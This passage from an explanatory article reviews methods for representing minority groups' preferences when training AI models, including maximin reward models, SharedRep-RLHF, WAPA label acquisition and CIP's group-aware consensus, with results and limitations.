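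They then compared trained language models with the original, using GPT-4 to judge which answer suited each group. In one set of preferences, GPT-4 chose the trained model's answer for the smaller group 45% of the time when a single reward model learned from ten-to-one data, 52% when it learned from equal groups, and 60% with maximin. The maximin model also learned from equal groups, so equalising the numbers accounted for about half of the improvement over the ten-to-one model and maximin for the rest. In two other sets of preferences, maximin added only 2 or 3 points to the result from equal groups, and with 50 test prompts such small gaps could be due to chance.

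Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that the method does badly when the worst-off group is also a small minority. When they repeated one experiment, the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it came close to parity with the majority. This is because each group's reward model learns only from that group's labels, and its error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels. If a group supplies 100 labels out of 10,000, the error can be about ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000.

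Their own method, SharedRep-RLHF, learns a set of features from everyone's labels, then estimates how much weight each group gives to each feature. If both groups like clear answers, for example, the majority's labels help the model to recognise clarity for the minority too. The method still trains the language model for the worst-off group. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on film reviews and school mathematics, with simulated groups that cared to different degrees about qualities such as brevity and guiding questions. A higher score means that the minority was more satisfied:

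| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

SharedRep did better throughout on the reviews, but on mathematics MaxMin overtook it above 10%. Borrowing from the majority therefore seems most useful when a group has supplied very few labels. It may also fail where the group's answers are most valuable. If only people who have been on a psychiatric ward care whether a reply sounds like a nurse's, the majority's labels contain little that would help a model learn this preference. Oversampling lets a developer learn such preferences from the group itself.

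Both methods also require knowing which group is worst off, and preference labels can't show this on their own. A reward model predicts choices from the gap between two scores, so adding three points to every score in one group would leave that group's predicted choices unchanged but could easily change which group appeared worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues address this by assuming that every group's scores have a particular mathematical form. That makes the comparison well defined, but it doesn't show that a score of 2 means the same to a fluent speaker as to someone who stutters. A developer should also ask people directly how often the assistant fails them.

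### Whose real answers should a developer pay for?

Developers increasingly use a model to predict people's preferences, and pay for real answers only in some cases. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a method for choosing those cases, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA).

In WAPA, a person's utility, Uᵢ, is a measure of how accurate the developer's labels for that person are. It is 1 minus the average squared error. If a model gives a 70% chance that a woman prefers answer A, and she does prefer it, the squared error is 0.3², or 0.09. Paying for her real answer reduces this to 0. WAPA chooses which answers to buy by maximising

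J = Σ wᵢ h(Uᵢ + ε), where h(u) = u^ρ / ρ

When ρ is 0, h is the logarithm of u. The weight wᵢ is a fixed priority that the developer sets. For example, a tutoring service might give more weight to students who like guiding questions. The number ρ sets a separate priority for people whose labels are currently inaccurate. At ρ = 1 only the weighted average matters, and lower values favour the people the labels represent worst. The small constant ε keeps the formula from giving extreme results when someone's utility is close to 0.

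For a small improvement in a person's labels, the gain in J is approximately

improvement × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^(ρ − 1)

Ding and colleagues mostly used ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5. With these values and equal fixed weights wᵢ, the same expected improvement counts (1.4 / 1.1)⁶, or about 4.25, times as much for someone at 0.6 as for someone at 0.9. This extra priority shrinks as the person's labels improve, whereas wᵢ stays the same.

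The formula connects the average with maximin. With the voice assistant's scores divided by 10, it gives X at ρ = 1 and Y at ρ = −5, switching at about −2.1. Ding and colleagues prove that if ρ is low enough, maximising J gives the maximin result whatever the fixed weights are, provided that only one allocation achieves it. A developer that chooses a very low ρ therefore can't also use the weights to favour a particular group.

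WAPA collected real answers for 20% of the comparisons, and a model supplied the rest. The labels were more accurate than those from the other selection methods, both on average and for the worst-represented tenth of people. Ding and colleagues also doubled the fixed weight of a target group that made up about a tenth of the people. At ρ = 1, the group received over a third of the questions and its labels became 9 to 10 percentage points more accurate, but accuracy fell slightly for people overall and for the worst-represented tenth. When they combined the doubled weight with ρ = −5, the target group's accuracy rose by about 4 points and the overall average fell by no more than 0.2 points.

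Changing ρ alone made little difference. With equal fixed weights, lowering it from 1 to −5 improved the labels of the worst-represented tenth by less than 0.3 points. This is probably because people started out close together, at about 0.82 on average and 0.77 for that tenth. With a gap of that size, an improvement for that tenth counts only about 1.25 times as much as one for the average person.

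Training on WAPA's labels achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement from replacing every guessed label with a real one. But the choice of which people to favour hardly affected the finished models, and it mattered less than choosing informative questions. Across four settings of w and ρ in two of the datasets, each measure of how well the models predicted people's preferences varied by at most 0.13 points, while WAPA beat random selection by at least 0.37 points.

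The target groups were also random tenths of the people in each dataset, so their members shared no disability, history or opinion. The people were fictional profiles with synthetic preferences, and the researchers simulated data collection by revealing labels that already existed. A real developer would have to find former psychiatric patients and persuade them to answer.

In WAPA, asking someone more questions only makes their labels more accurate. Despite the paper's title, it doesn't give their answers more weight, because every comparison counts equally in the final training. The trained model also receives each person's profile, so it can learn to answer people differently. This avoids many conflicts over tone or length, but it can't settle whether a chatbot should send the police to someone's home, because the person who wrote the message and her worried family can't each have their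 own rule.

### People with unpopular opinions

Methods like these depend on models that can predict what a particular person would say. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets in which many people had rated the same texts. The more a person disagreed with the other raters, the less accurately the algorithms predicted that person's ratings. For a rater one standard deviation above average in disagreement, the squared error was about 0.025 higher, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error.

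They also expected the algorithms to do better with people who had supplied more labels, but found no significant benefit. This is discouraging for a developer that hopes to understand a few unusual people by asking each hundreds of questions. However, the study only measured correlations and didn't test what happens when the same person gives more labels. Some annotators who often disagree with others may also be careless, which would make them hard to predict too.

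The result points to a possible weakness in WAPA, which uses three other models to estimate whose labels are wrong. If all of the models make the same mistake about people with unpopular opinions, they will agree, and WAPA may give those people no further attention. A developer could guard against this by reserving part of its budget for questioning randomly chosen people.

### When every group has to agree

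The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which worked with Anthropic on the public's constitution for Claude, has since used a similar voting method for other chatbots. CIP calls it group-aware consensus in *Community Models*. A principle passes only if it has high support in every group of like-minded voters, so the method avoids weights.

Polis, the voting site that CIP uses, can score a statement by multiplying the shares of each group that agree with it. Suppose one group has 90 people and another has 10. A principle supported by 90% of the large group and 20% of the small group would get 83 of the 100 votes but score 0.18. A principle supported by 60% of each group would get only 60 votes but rank higher, with a score of 0.36.

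CIP tried the process with several communities, including Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian influencers and people returning to society after long prison sentences. The former prisoners pointed out that therapists who work for parole departments can tell parole agents what they hear. Under their principles, the chatbot should therefore refer people to a lawyer before referring them to a parole officer. CIP thinks outside experts would probably have missed this.

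All three communities finished their principles and got a working chatbot, but many members didn't use it much. CIP concluded that people can usually get what they want from a personal chatbot by asking for it, and that shared rules matter more for systems that individuals can't control, such as a hospital's triage software. The developer of such a system can't give everyone a different answer, so it has to decide how much each person's views should count.

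Group-aware consensus works less well when the system must act and the groups want opposite things. If one group rejects alerting the police and another rejects never alerting them, neither principle passes, and the developer's existing rule stays in force. If two of 100 voters stutter, they would also probably be too few for the software to treat as a group.

Oversampling could suddenly take a small group from almost no influence to a veto if the software groups participants by how they vote and lets any group's dissent block a principle. If the developer recruits 50 people who stutter, and they vote alike, the software may treat them as one of these groups. Design weights wouldn't reverse this, because the method uses the rate of agreement within each group, regardless of the group's size. A developer that uses this method should therefore decide which groups may block a principle before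 it decides how many of their members to recruit.
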